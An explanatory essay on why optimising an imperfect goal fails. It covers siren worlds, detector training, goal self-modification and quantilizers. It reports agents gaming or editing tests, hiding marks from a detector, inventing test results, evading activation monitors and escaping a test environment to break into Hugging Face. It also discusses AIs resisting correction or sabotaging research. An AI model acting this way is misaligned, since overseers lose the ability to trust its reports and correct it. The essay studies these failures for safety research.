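A search of ten million candidates finds about ten good futures and almost certainly no deceptive ones. A search of a trillion, with equally careful inspectors, finds a million good futures and about a thousand deceptive ones, and one of the deceptive ones gets the top score.

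Armstrong's first remedy is to search less. This works well if people know roughly how common each sort of future is, but they have no obvious way to find out. They can't count the deceptive futures in a sample, because those are the ones they mistake for the best.

His second remedy is to lower the standard and choose at random among the futures that seem acceptable. A reader called Lumifer suggested taking the first future that passes, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than limiting the search. In the example, 1,000 of every 1,001 futures that pass are good, so the first to pass is good 99.9 per cent of the time, however long it takes to appear.

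Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula for AI systems that produce many answers and submit one that a checker accepts. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is good, $\tau$ the chance that the checker accepts a good candidate, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a bad one. If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, its chance of success after $N$ candidates is

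$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big),\qquad a=\tau p,\quad s=a+f(1-p).$$

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one candidate passes, and $a/s$ is the share of passing candidates that are good. Searching more candidates raises the chance that one passes but doesn't change that share, so the chance of success can't exceed $a/s$. If the system instead submits the highest-scoring candidate, its chance of success approaches the share of good candidates among the very highest scorers as the search grows. In Armstrong's case, that share is zero.

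However, if the relaxed inspection wrongly accepts one bad future in 100,000, about ten bad futures pass for every good one and the ceiling falls to 9 per cent. Another reader pointed to a likely source of such errors. Futures run by an AI whose makers got its goal almost right might look superb, and may well be more common than those run by an AI whose goal is entirely right.

Armstrong also suggested searching only realistic futures. Suppose people face 25 important yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch on a particular AI. That gives $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible futures, which is probably too few to include an impostor. He added that this would work only if none of the AIs involved was trying to win the inspectors' approval. One reader showed how easily that condition could fail. One of the decisions might be whether to invest in a small company that would later build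 a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser can exist only if people choose a future that contains it, so it has a reason to make that future attractive to inspectors. In that future, it could put up billboards with persuasive arguments for building it, in case an inspector looked at that street.

### Is the best-looking future worse than average?

Several readers thought Armstrong had not justified his conclusion. They argued that narrowing the search does not lower the proportion of deceptive futures, since a random sample of ten million contains, on average, the same proportion as a sample of a trillion. Armstrong answered that the proportion doesn't matter when the highest-scoring future is chosen, because a single deceptive one is then enough to make the choice go wrong.

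The readers' better point was that the future that looks best may not be the best but can still be better than most. If the inspectors' score is people's best estimate of quality, the top scorer would seem a better choice than a random future with a lower score. Armstrong replied that resources are finite, so the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. One reader objected that the things people value tend to go together. A car designed for speed and efficiency will be aerodynamic even if nobody asks for it, and a society with more education and wealth usually has less crime. Armstrong said this may be true of most worlds that do well on a measure but not of the one that does best. Asked years later whether the real lesson was to model uncertainty about values more carefully, he largely agreed, though he thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful.

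Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact condition that settles much of this dispute. Rank all candidates by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let $Q(u)$ be the average true worth of candidates at rank $u$. The expected worth of the top scorer among $N$ candidates is

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ gives more weight to the highest ranks as $N$ grows. With 64 candidates, about half the weight falls on the top 1 per cent. If $Q$ never falls as rank rises, a wider search never does harm. So the readers were right that a mismatch between the best-looking candidate and the best one is not enough to make a wider search harmful. True worth must also drop somewhere among the high scores, as it does in the top billionth of the example.

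Whether it drops depends largely on how common extreme errors are, as in Maier and colleagues' account of Goodhart's law. If the errors are largest for the worst candidates, the winner can even be worse than a random candidate. Armstrong's futures could well fit this pattern, since concealment would most improve the appearance of a future with something terrible in it, but he assumed this without demonstrating it.

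Gui and colleagues found that such reversals were rare, and occurred only in code generation, when reward models, which are trained to score AI answers, picked the best of up to 32 real answers. This is mildly reassuring about small searches, but not about large ones. They also prove that a fault confined to the top billionth of candidates has almost no effect until the search covers about a billion. We therefore can't tell from a series of successful small searches whether a larger one will fail.

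An experiment with a simulated robot arm comes closer to Armstrong's set-up, because the robot chooses among predicted outcomes. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in a paper on reward hacking in robot control, had a simulator predict the result of each candidate movement and added errors of around ten centimetres to its predictions of where objects would be. They selected the best movement from those the simulator predicted to be safe. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of choices that were in fact unsafe rose from 95 to 161. No rule based on the simulator's predictions could have filtered out these unsafe choices.

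The wider search still helped a little overall. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, the robot completed 43.8 per cent of its attempts safely with one candidate and 47.0 per cent with 75. A perfect simulator would have raised the latter figure to 49.8 per cent, so the errors removed about half of the possible gain. Khattar and colleagues also tried something like Armstrong's second remedy, picking at random among the candidates while favouring high scorers. When the simulator made the arm respond too strongly, this raised safe completion from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent, but picking almost regardless of score lost most of that benefit.

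### Fakes that pass every test: Carmichael numbers

Armstrong's inspectors fail because a future is too big to check completely. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, considers the worse possibility that no practical check would distinguish a good future from one that only looks good. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares this possibility to a flaw in an old test for prime numbers.

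Fermat's test for whether $n$ is prime starts with another number $a$, called the base, that shares no factor with $n$. It checks whether $a^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. With base 2, 7 passes because $2^6=64$ is one more than a multiple of 7, while 9 fails because $2^8=256$ leaves a remainder of 4. Every prime passes with every such base, and most composite numbers fail with many of them.

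The number 561 is composite, since it equals 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes the test for every base $a$ that shares no factor with it. Because 3, 11 and 17 are prime, $a^2$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, as does $a^{10}$ when divided by 11 and $a^{16}$ when divided by 17. Since 560 happens to be a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, $a^{560}$ leaves a remainder of 1 in all three cases, and therefore also when divided by 561. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors, whereas 561 passes because of this coincidence. Composite numbers that pass for every such base are called Carmichael numbers.

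Only seven composite numbers below 10,000 pass the test, compared with 1,229 primes, so a randomly chosen number that passes is nearly always prime. But suppose somebody searches below 10,000 for a number that passes and is also the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. The only one is 1,729, which is 7 × 13 × 19. No prime meets the second condition, so the search could only return a composite number.

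ARC worries about a planner that searches for actions after which cameras will show happy people. The cameras might show them because people are happy or because someone has tampered with the cameras. If tampering is easier than making people happy, the search will select tampering, just as the demand for cubes selected 1,729. The AI's predictive model might forecast the camera images correctly without containing any efficient way to tell the two cases apart. Then neither asking the AI for an honest answer nor studying its internal workings would reveal whether the cameras had been tampered with.

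The comparison also gives some grounds for hope, because better tests for primes exist. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, checks intermediate steps of the same calculation. With base 2, $2^{140}$ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and $67^2=4{,}489$ leaves a remainder of 1. If $n$ is prime, only the remainders 1 and $n-1$ have squares that leave a remainder of 1, so 561 must be composite. But ARC points out that people had Fermat's test for many years before anyone found such improvements in the 1970s. ARC knows of no case where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient test can tell them apart. Even so, the post puts the chance of a general guarantee strong enough to rule out tampering at only about 20 per cent.

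Without a guarantee, people could install more cameras and fix each weakness as they find it. ARC warns that this could produce systems that work well for a long time and then abruptly disempower humanity, once tampering with everything becomes easier than doing the job. A more modest plan is to make the sensors robust enough that nobody could defeat them by accident. That would protect against a planner that tries random actions, but not one that searches hard for actions that give the best reading.

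### Rejecting with a detector or training on it

People can use a test to choose among finished candidates or to shape candidates while making them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 Alignment Forum post, argues that these uses have very different results. It calls an AI "aligned" if it wants what its designers want. It supposes that only 10 per cent of the designers' ideas for building an aligned AI would work, and that a detector passes 90 per cent of aligned AIs and fails 90 per cent of misaligned ones.

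Imagine 1,000 AIs built from these ideas.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Built | 100 | 900 |
| Pass the detector | 90 | 90 |
| Fail the detector | 10 | 810 |

Designers who discard every AI that fails the detector, and keep trying until one passes, end up with an aligned AI half the time. They need between five and six attempts on average. If they instead penalise the AI during training whenever it fails, the result depends on how much a misaligned AI must change to pass. The post assumes that a small adjustment is enough. Training then makes that adjustment, so every AI passes, and the chance that it is aligned is still about 10 per cent.

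The post illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a phrase and gives the money to the first who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so anyone who doesn't speak French can look up the translation before claiming the prize.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) helps explain why selection is gentler than training. Choosing the best of $n$ outputs can return only something the original system produced. It can make any particular output at most $n$ times as likely as before, so a one-in-a-billion trick remains very unlikely after a choice among ten. Training can make the same trick routine. There is some evidence that training against a detector does this. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) cites an experiment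 in which language models learned to evade a monitor of their internal activity when they were rewarded for lower monitor scores.

The argument for holding the detector back depends on how many ideas work and how much more likely aligned AIs are to pass than misaligned ones. If only 1 per cent of ideas work and aligned AIs are only twice as likely to pass, an AI that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being aligned. The argument also depends on the AI behaving normally during the test, which is doubtful for models that suspect they are being tested.

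*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that training on a test might also produce more aligned AIs. The odds that a passing AI is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times likelier aligned AIs are to pass than misaligned ones. In the example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and aligned AIs are nine times as likely to pass, so a passing AI has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If training on the test made it worthless as a detector but raised the share of aligned AIs to 60 per cent, that would still be better than rejecting the AIs that fail. This could happen if a test had more influence on an AI's values early in training, before the AI was capable enough to fake a pass. The reply gives no evidence that it would happen, but it shows that the similarity between failing and passing AIs doesn't settle whether to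 train on the test. Cost matters too, because a developer that can afford only one attempt cannot discard an AI that fails.

### When an outcome test can be trusted

A second detector would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Of the 1,000 AIs, 81 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass both, so an AI that passed both would have a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. If the same misaligned AIs fooled both detectors, the second would add nothing. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Human inspectors share weaknesses too, so a hundred people looking at a siren world might do little better than one.

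Retries create a subtler problem. The calculation above assumes that each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, but nobody knows the true figure, and each failure is evidence that it is lower. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be manageable, with 20 per cent of ideas working, or so hard that none work. An AI that passes on the first attempt still has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. If five attempts fail and the sixth passes, the chance is 34 per cent, and if ten fail and the eleventh passes, it is 19 per cent.

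A similar pattern appears when language models retry mathematics problems until an automatic checker accepts an answer. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, asked human experts to re-examine accepted solutions. The experts judged 28 per cent of them wrong when the problem had needed two attempts, and 49 per cent wrong when it had needed five to eight. The problems that needed more attempts were also harder, which is why a solution accepted after many attempts deserves less trust.

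Reusing the same test to choose improvements adds a further error. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score overstated accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points; with 256, by 1 to 5 points.

How much these errors matter depends on whether people can undo them. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models retry programming tasks until their code passed a set of imperfect tests, and subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and for weak models it could be zero when the penalty exceeded the reward for a correct program. Mathematical proofs are an exception, because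 a proof checker doesn't accept false proofs, so people can safely search for as long as they like.

The same reasoning applies to futures. If accepting a bad future loses $c$ times as much as accepting a good one gains, acceptance is worthwhile only when the chance that the future is good exceeds $c/(1+c)$. A 50 per cent chance is enough when mistakes are easy to reverse. When $c$ is 1,000, the threshold is about 99.9 per cent, which is the ceiling in Armstrong's example, so accepting a future can at best break even. The value of $c$ could easily be higher if the mistake is permanent and people could otherwise have waited and chosen again.

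Outcome testing therefore works best when the search is weak, the tests fail independently, a candidate passes within a few attempts, and people can reverse a mistake. Testing a handwritten X can meet the first three conditions fairly well. People might write 20 candidate goals and use a trustworthy predictor to find out what a capable machine would do with each. The machine would search very hard for a high score on X, but that search would favour futures that please inspectors only if X rewards appearances. A machine maximising compression would fill the world with encryption devices, and disguising them in the prediction would not raise its score. Siren worlds become a serious danger if X rewards human approval, or if people have a machine generate billions of candidates until one passes.

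## Systems that rewrite themselves to raise a score

A goal that passes an outcome test is safe only while the system keeps pursuing it. A self-improving AI can rewrite any part of its program, including the part that contains its goal. Omohundro argued that a maximiser would leave its goal alone, because it judges every change by its current goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how the system values the future.

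### Which agents keep their goals

In their model, each action has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it chooses the goal function it will have from the next step onwards, which may be the one it has already. (In a variant, it chooses its policy, the rule that selects its actions.) The goal function awards a score between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent ranks actions by the expected total:

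$$Q(a_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u(h_k)\Big].$$

Here $h_k$ is the history of the world up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later scores count for less. The formula does not specify whether $u$ is the present goal function or its replacement, or whether the agent accounts for how a new goal would change its behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its goal function with one that always awards the top score. Suppose the program has ten games left, scores one point per win and would win six of them. After the swap, it would have no reason to play well and would win none. The table ignores the discount factor $\gamma$ for simplicity.

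| Agent | Goal function it uses to score the future | Behaviour it expects of itself | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Same as now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Whatever the new goal leads to | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent swaps its goal for one that always gives a score of 1. A theorem in the paper shows that this is its best plan in every situation, because it gives the highest possible total. The ignorant agent sees no difference between swapping its goal and keeping it, so it might wreck its own program by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal.

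The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original goal, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by that goal in the situations that actually arise. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a new policy would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so installing this policy would lower its expected score, and an agent that always picks the best action would not install it. The same reasoning applies to every later rewrite. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Its goal function does not need a clause forbidding self-modification.

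This helps anyone with a safe X, because the goal survives even though the model lets the agent make any edit at any time. But the model assumes that the agent knows exactly what each edit will do, and a system that misjudges an edit could still corrupt its goal. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its observations, as Ring and Orseau's agents did with the delusion box. The chess program would keep its goal of winning but might alter the chessboard software so that it appeared to win.

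The theorem implies that a realistic agent would protect a bad goal as well as a good one, so it would resist correction as Omohundro's chess robot would. Everitt and colleagues add that if the designers meant the goal to improve as the agent learned more, the agent would have a reason to modify itself to stop learning.

### Doing nothing, and drifting

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, reaches a very different conclusion using a sliding-block puzzle. A system has to put eight numbered tiles in order on a nine-square grid. It scores 100 for solving the puzzle, minus 1 for each move. The example puzzle takes two moves to solve, so the best possible score is 98. Menezes then lets the system replace its goal function with one that always returns infinity. No score can be higher, so the system makes the replacement and stops, leaving the puzzle unsolved.

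He argues that no safeguard can prevent this, because a superintelligence could by definition defeat any protection a human designed. If he is right, every written X ends in inactivity, which is useless but not catastrophic. Until then, the system poses the usual dangers, so he concludes that protecting the goal function better makes a system more dangerous by keeping it active for longer.

The puzzle-solver is a hedonistic agent, since Menezes scores the edit by the new function, which awards infinity. A realistic agent would judge the edit by the original function, under which an unsolved puzzle never scores more than 0. It would therefore solve the puzzle, score 98, and have no reason to defeat the safeguards. So Menezes is wrong about designed superintelligences in general, but his argument may apply to some of them. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to seek reward at each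 step have an incentive to edit their goals. They also don't expect such agents to be reliably inert. An agent with an infinite score has nothing more to gain, but one that gets at most 1 per step might try to survive for as long as possible, and could be hard to stop.

Some designers might want the goal to change, because people's ideas about what is good improve. The written goal, X, could instruct the system to pursue some aim and to replace X with a better version in the same spirit. Small errors might then build up from one version to the next. A more hopeful possibility is that each version differs less from the last, as successive drawings of a fractal do when the detail becomes finer. A very advanced system could then rewrite itself repeatedly with hardly any further change to its goal.

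Even if each revision changes the goal less than the one before, the goal may end up too far from the first version, because the largest changes come early. Suppose the first revision moves the goal by one unit and each later revision moves it half as far as the one before. The total drift never exceeds two units, but that may already be too much. If the steps shrink more slowly, the drift may have no limit. For example, if the second revision moves the goal by half a unit, the third by a third, and so on, a million revisions in the same direction add up to about 14 units, and the total keeps growing without an upper limit.

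### Would an AI avoid improving itself?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib doubts that a capable system would start improving itself. People have reason to fear a more capable system whose goals differ from theirs, and Salib argues that an AI considering whether to build one would have the same reason.

An AI that makes paperclips could copy its goal function into a stronger successor, but if the function counts only the paperclips each system makes, the successor becomes a competitor for the same steel. A function that counts everybody's paperclips avoids this problem. But a trained system often learns a goal that was merely correlated with its reward in training. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. Its successor, trained on the same reward, might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting.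 The successor would make more paperclips, but it would fail by the first AI's standard.

Salib expects an AI to be able to see this danger before it can improve itself, and to be able to improve itself before it can make a successor share its goals. He reasons that seeing the danger takes only part of the understanding that self-improvement takes, and that a capable system with the right goals is harder to build than a merely capable one. Systems of roughly human ability would therefore put off improving themselves if they had the choice, which would give people more time to work on safety. He adds that AIs might cooperate to prevent people from building stronger systems, for instance by planting errors in researchers' code.

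The argument is strongest for systems with learned goals that nobody can read. It is much weaker for a system whose goal is the formula X, because the system could give its successor the same formula if it knew how to make the successor follow it. Writing the goal down exactly would then remove one obstacle to runaway self-improvement. An AI that sabotaged research to protect its goal would presumably also sabotage attempts to correct that goal, so the sabotage is less reassuring than Salib suggests.

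### The Darwin Gödel Machine

People have already built programming agents that rewrite themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is close to following the instruction "improve yourself to maximise X", where X is the share of programming tasks solved. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

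The machine keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a small set of programming tasks, followed by larger sets if it does well.
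5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that the machine used to compare agents, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. Given Hu and Tang's result about reusing the same test to choose improvements, one would expect the smaller gain on the full set.

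Most of the improvement was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although the machine had not used Polyglot in that run. Successive rewrites had given it better editing tools and a routine for trying a problem several times and choosing the best attempt. Progress soon levelled off when the original agent did all the rewriting, so improved agents seem to be better at making further improvements.

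But the agents could not change the language model they ran on, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Each successor ran on the same model as its parent and so had little chance to acquire different goals, which also limits what we can conclude from the experiment about Salib's argument.

The language model sometimes made up the results of tests it had never run, so Zhang and colleagues also ran the machine with a different score, meant to stop this. The agents' code marked each real use of a tool, and a detector searched the model's own text for imitations of those marks. In 150 rounds, one agent legitimately reached 1.67 on a scale from 0 to 2. Another reached 2.0 after only two rewrites because it had stopped recording the marks, despite an instruction to leave them alone. This left the detector with nothing to find but did not stop the model from making up results.

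Anyone who picked the highest-scoring agent would have chosen this one. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it did not prevent gaming, because an agent could still change what the detector read, just as the coding agent in the power-grid example could edit its simulator. A comment beside the altered code describes the change as a more structured way to keep the log, so the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. The machine would have favoured the change either way. Still, the researchers noticed the gaming, which did no harm, and used the archive to trace it to a single edit.

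Later systems leave less of the process fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on whole lines of descent. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often programming agents game their tests by giving them tasks that they could not complete honestly. The researchers took tasks from existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions and not to change the tests.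 An agent that passes must have broken these rules, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

When the researchers changed one expected answer in the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76 per cent of complex tasks drawn from SWE-bench and 2.9 per cent of simpler, single-file tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that passed without following the instructions. More capable models generally cheated more often, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

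| Remedy | Effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, simple tasks | GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% | OpenAI's o3 still cheated in 33% |
| Stricter instructions, complex tasks | GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% | Claude Opus 4.1 fell only from 55% to 50% |
| Hiding the tests | Cheating fell almost to zero | Agents solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Making the tests read-only | Agents could no longer edit the tests | Other ways of cheating still worked |
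| Letting the agent hand a faulty task to a person | GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12% | The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller |

Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but it raised cheating on the impossible ones from 33 to 38 per cent. When Zhong and colleagues had AI monitors read records of the cheating, the monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases in the simple tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent in the complex ones.

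These rates would overstate how often the agents cheat in ordinary work, where the tests are usually right and an honest solution exists. They are more relevant to a system that has run out of honest ways to raise its score, which could easily happen if the system never stops trying to raise it.

### Cheating rates in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find a piece of text hidden in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to get the text by forbidden means, such as searching the internet for the answer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

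Unlike Zhong and colleagues, AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and it suspects that training methods matter more. Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable check, because their answers did not consistently disclose it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

How much cheating people find also depends on how carefully they look. NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of logs from a set of cybersecurity tasks called Cybench. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, later audited 1,518 runs by 22 models and found that when the instructions did not mention cheating, 37.1 per cent of passes involved it. Some of this gap may come from differences in the models and test conditions. Even a careful audit reveals little if the auditors don't know what to look for.

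Kouremetis also tested whether instructions could stop the cheating. The rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent when the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. However, four models cheated more under stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

More recent figures show very large differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest figure, 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes one failure in which an agent assigned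 to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The tests differ too much to show a trend over time. But GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate makes it hard to argue that capable agents must cheat often.

### Is it enough to fix one hack at a time?

Most of these hacks did little damage, and people found them by inspection. Most problems reported from everyday use also seem to do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, most of them about misbehaviour other than such hacks. An AI classifier rated 79 per cent of the incidents as negligible or minor and 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they include only problems that users noticed.

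In a more serious case, one of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and a model kept looking for a way round it. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a successful break-in in July 2026. A group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The goal in both cases was only to pass a test, so giving an AI a harmless goal does not guarantee that it will pursue it safely.

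The evidence supports Marklund and colleagues' claim that nobody can list every failure in advance. Read-only tests left other ways to cheat, strict instructions changed the form of the cheating, and hiding a detector did not protect the marks it relied on. But designers may not need a complete list if the agent can hand a faulty task to a person. It then has an alternative to every trick, including those nobody has thought of. This option worked very well for two of the models in ImpossibleBench.

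The offer to let the models hand back a task worked because those models do not simply maximise their test scores. A maximiser would ignore the offer, since a task it hands back earns nothing. To stop a maximiser from cheating, designers have to change which actions score well, for example by hiding the tests or locking the files, but such repairs can leave other ways to cheat. The most encouraging results therefore come from agents unlike the one in the claim about X. The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to that agent, because its outer loop selects for high scores regardless of what the model inside was told.

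Low cheating rates are also less reassuring when a system modifies itself repeatedly. Suppose a system games its measure in 0.8 per cent of its rewrites, the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests, and that each rewrite is independent. Over 80 rewrites, the length of the main Darwin Gödel Machine runs, the chance of at least one gamed rewrite is about 47 per cent. With a check that caught nine in ten gamed rewrites, the chance that at least one went undetected would be about 6 per cent. However, gamed rewrites tend to score well, so the system is likely to build on any that the check misses.

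Repairs also depend on people keeping control of the score. Zhang and colleagues could have corrected their detector and started again, because the agents could not stop them. A capable realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe would have a reason to prevent such a correction. Designers who rely on repairs would have to find every serious flaw in X before the system could resist repair, and they could not infer how many flaws were left from the number they had already fixed.

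## Goals pursued only up to a limit

If designers can't find every flaw in X, they might instead build a system that pursues X only up to a limit. The flooded workshop, the seized reward button and the encryption device all came from a search for the highest possible score. A system that stops at an ordinary score might never produce any of them.

Giving the system a modest goal is not enough. Mickey's broom could score at most 1 for filling the cauldron, yet it flooded the workshop. In the talk that introduced the broom, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, explained that even when it is 99.9 per cent sure of success, it might fetch another bucket in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. The broom has no reason to stop because it can never be certain that it has succeeded.

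### Stopping at "good enough"

Another approach changes how the system chooses. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.99. Filling the cauldron and stopping scores 0.99, barring the workshop door scores 0.995, and flooding the workshop scores 0.999. All three pass and the rule doesn't favour the mild one, so the choice depends on which action the broom happens to consider first.

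Lowering the threshold doesn't exclude the flood, because an extreme action that scores higher than a mild one passes every threshold the mild one passes. Mickey could also reject suspiciously high scores by accepting only those between 0.98 and 0.992. That would exclude this flood, but not one with a 1 per cent chance of failure.

A satisficer might also build a maximiser, since building one is a very effective way to reach almost any threshold. MIRI's *New paper*, a 2015 summary of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, mentions this objection and presents her alternative, the quantilizer.

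### Quantilizers

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, such as that of a competent person doing the same job. It ranks these actions by their expected score on X, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one at random, weighted by its ordinary probability. With $q=0.01$, it picks from the top 1 per cent.

Let $D(a)$ be the ordinary probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The actions it keeps have a total ordinary probability of $q$, so it must scale each of them up by $1/q$ to make the new probabilities add up to 1. The actions it discards get zero. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a)$ is the harm that action $a$ does, and harm is never negative, then

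$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and $q=0.01$, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000.

Suppose Mickey's broom has seen how apprentices do the job.

| Action | Chance of a full cauldron | Apprentice | 0.01-quantilizer | Maximiser |
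|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the job | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the cauldron hastily | 0.9 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Fill it carefully and stop | 0.99 | Just under 10% | 99.99% | 0 |
| Keep fetching water until the workshop floods | 0.999 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100% |

The quantilizer fills the cauldron far more reliably than an apprentice, who succeeds about 73 per cent of the time, and it almost never causes a flood.

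The guarantee holds however badly the goal X is written, and it doesn't weaken as the system gets better at predicting scores, provided that the base distribution stays the same. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing achieves a higher expected score than quantilizing under the same cap. The claim about X concerns maximisers, so these results don't refute it, but quantilizing does offer a way to get some use out of a flawed X.

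### What the guarantee costs

A lower $q$ gives better results but a weaker guarantee. If the scores of ordinary actions follow a bell curve, the trade-off is as follows.

| $q$ | Average score, in standard deviations above ordinary behaviour | Greatest risk, if the ordinary risk is one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0 | One in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | One in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | One in 10,000 |
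| 0.001 | 3.37 | One in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | One in 100 |

Each tenfold increase in risk brings a smaller gain than the one before, so a moderate $q$ looks attractive for tasks that people already do fairly well.

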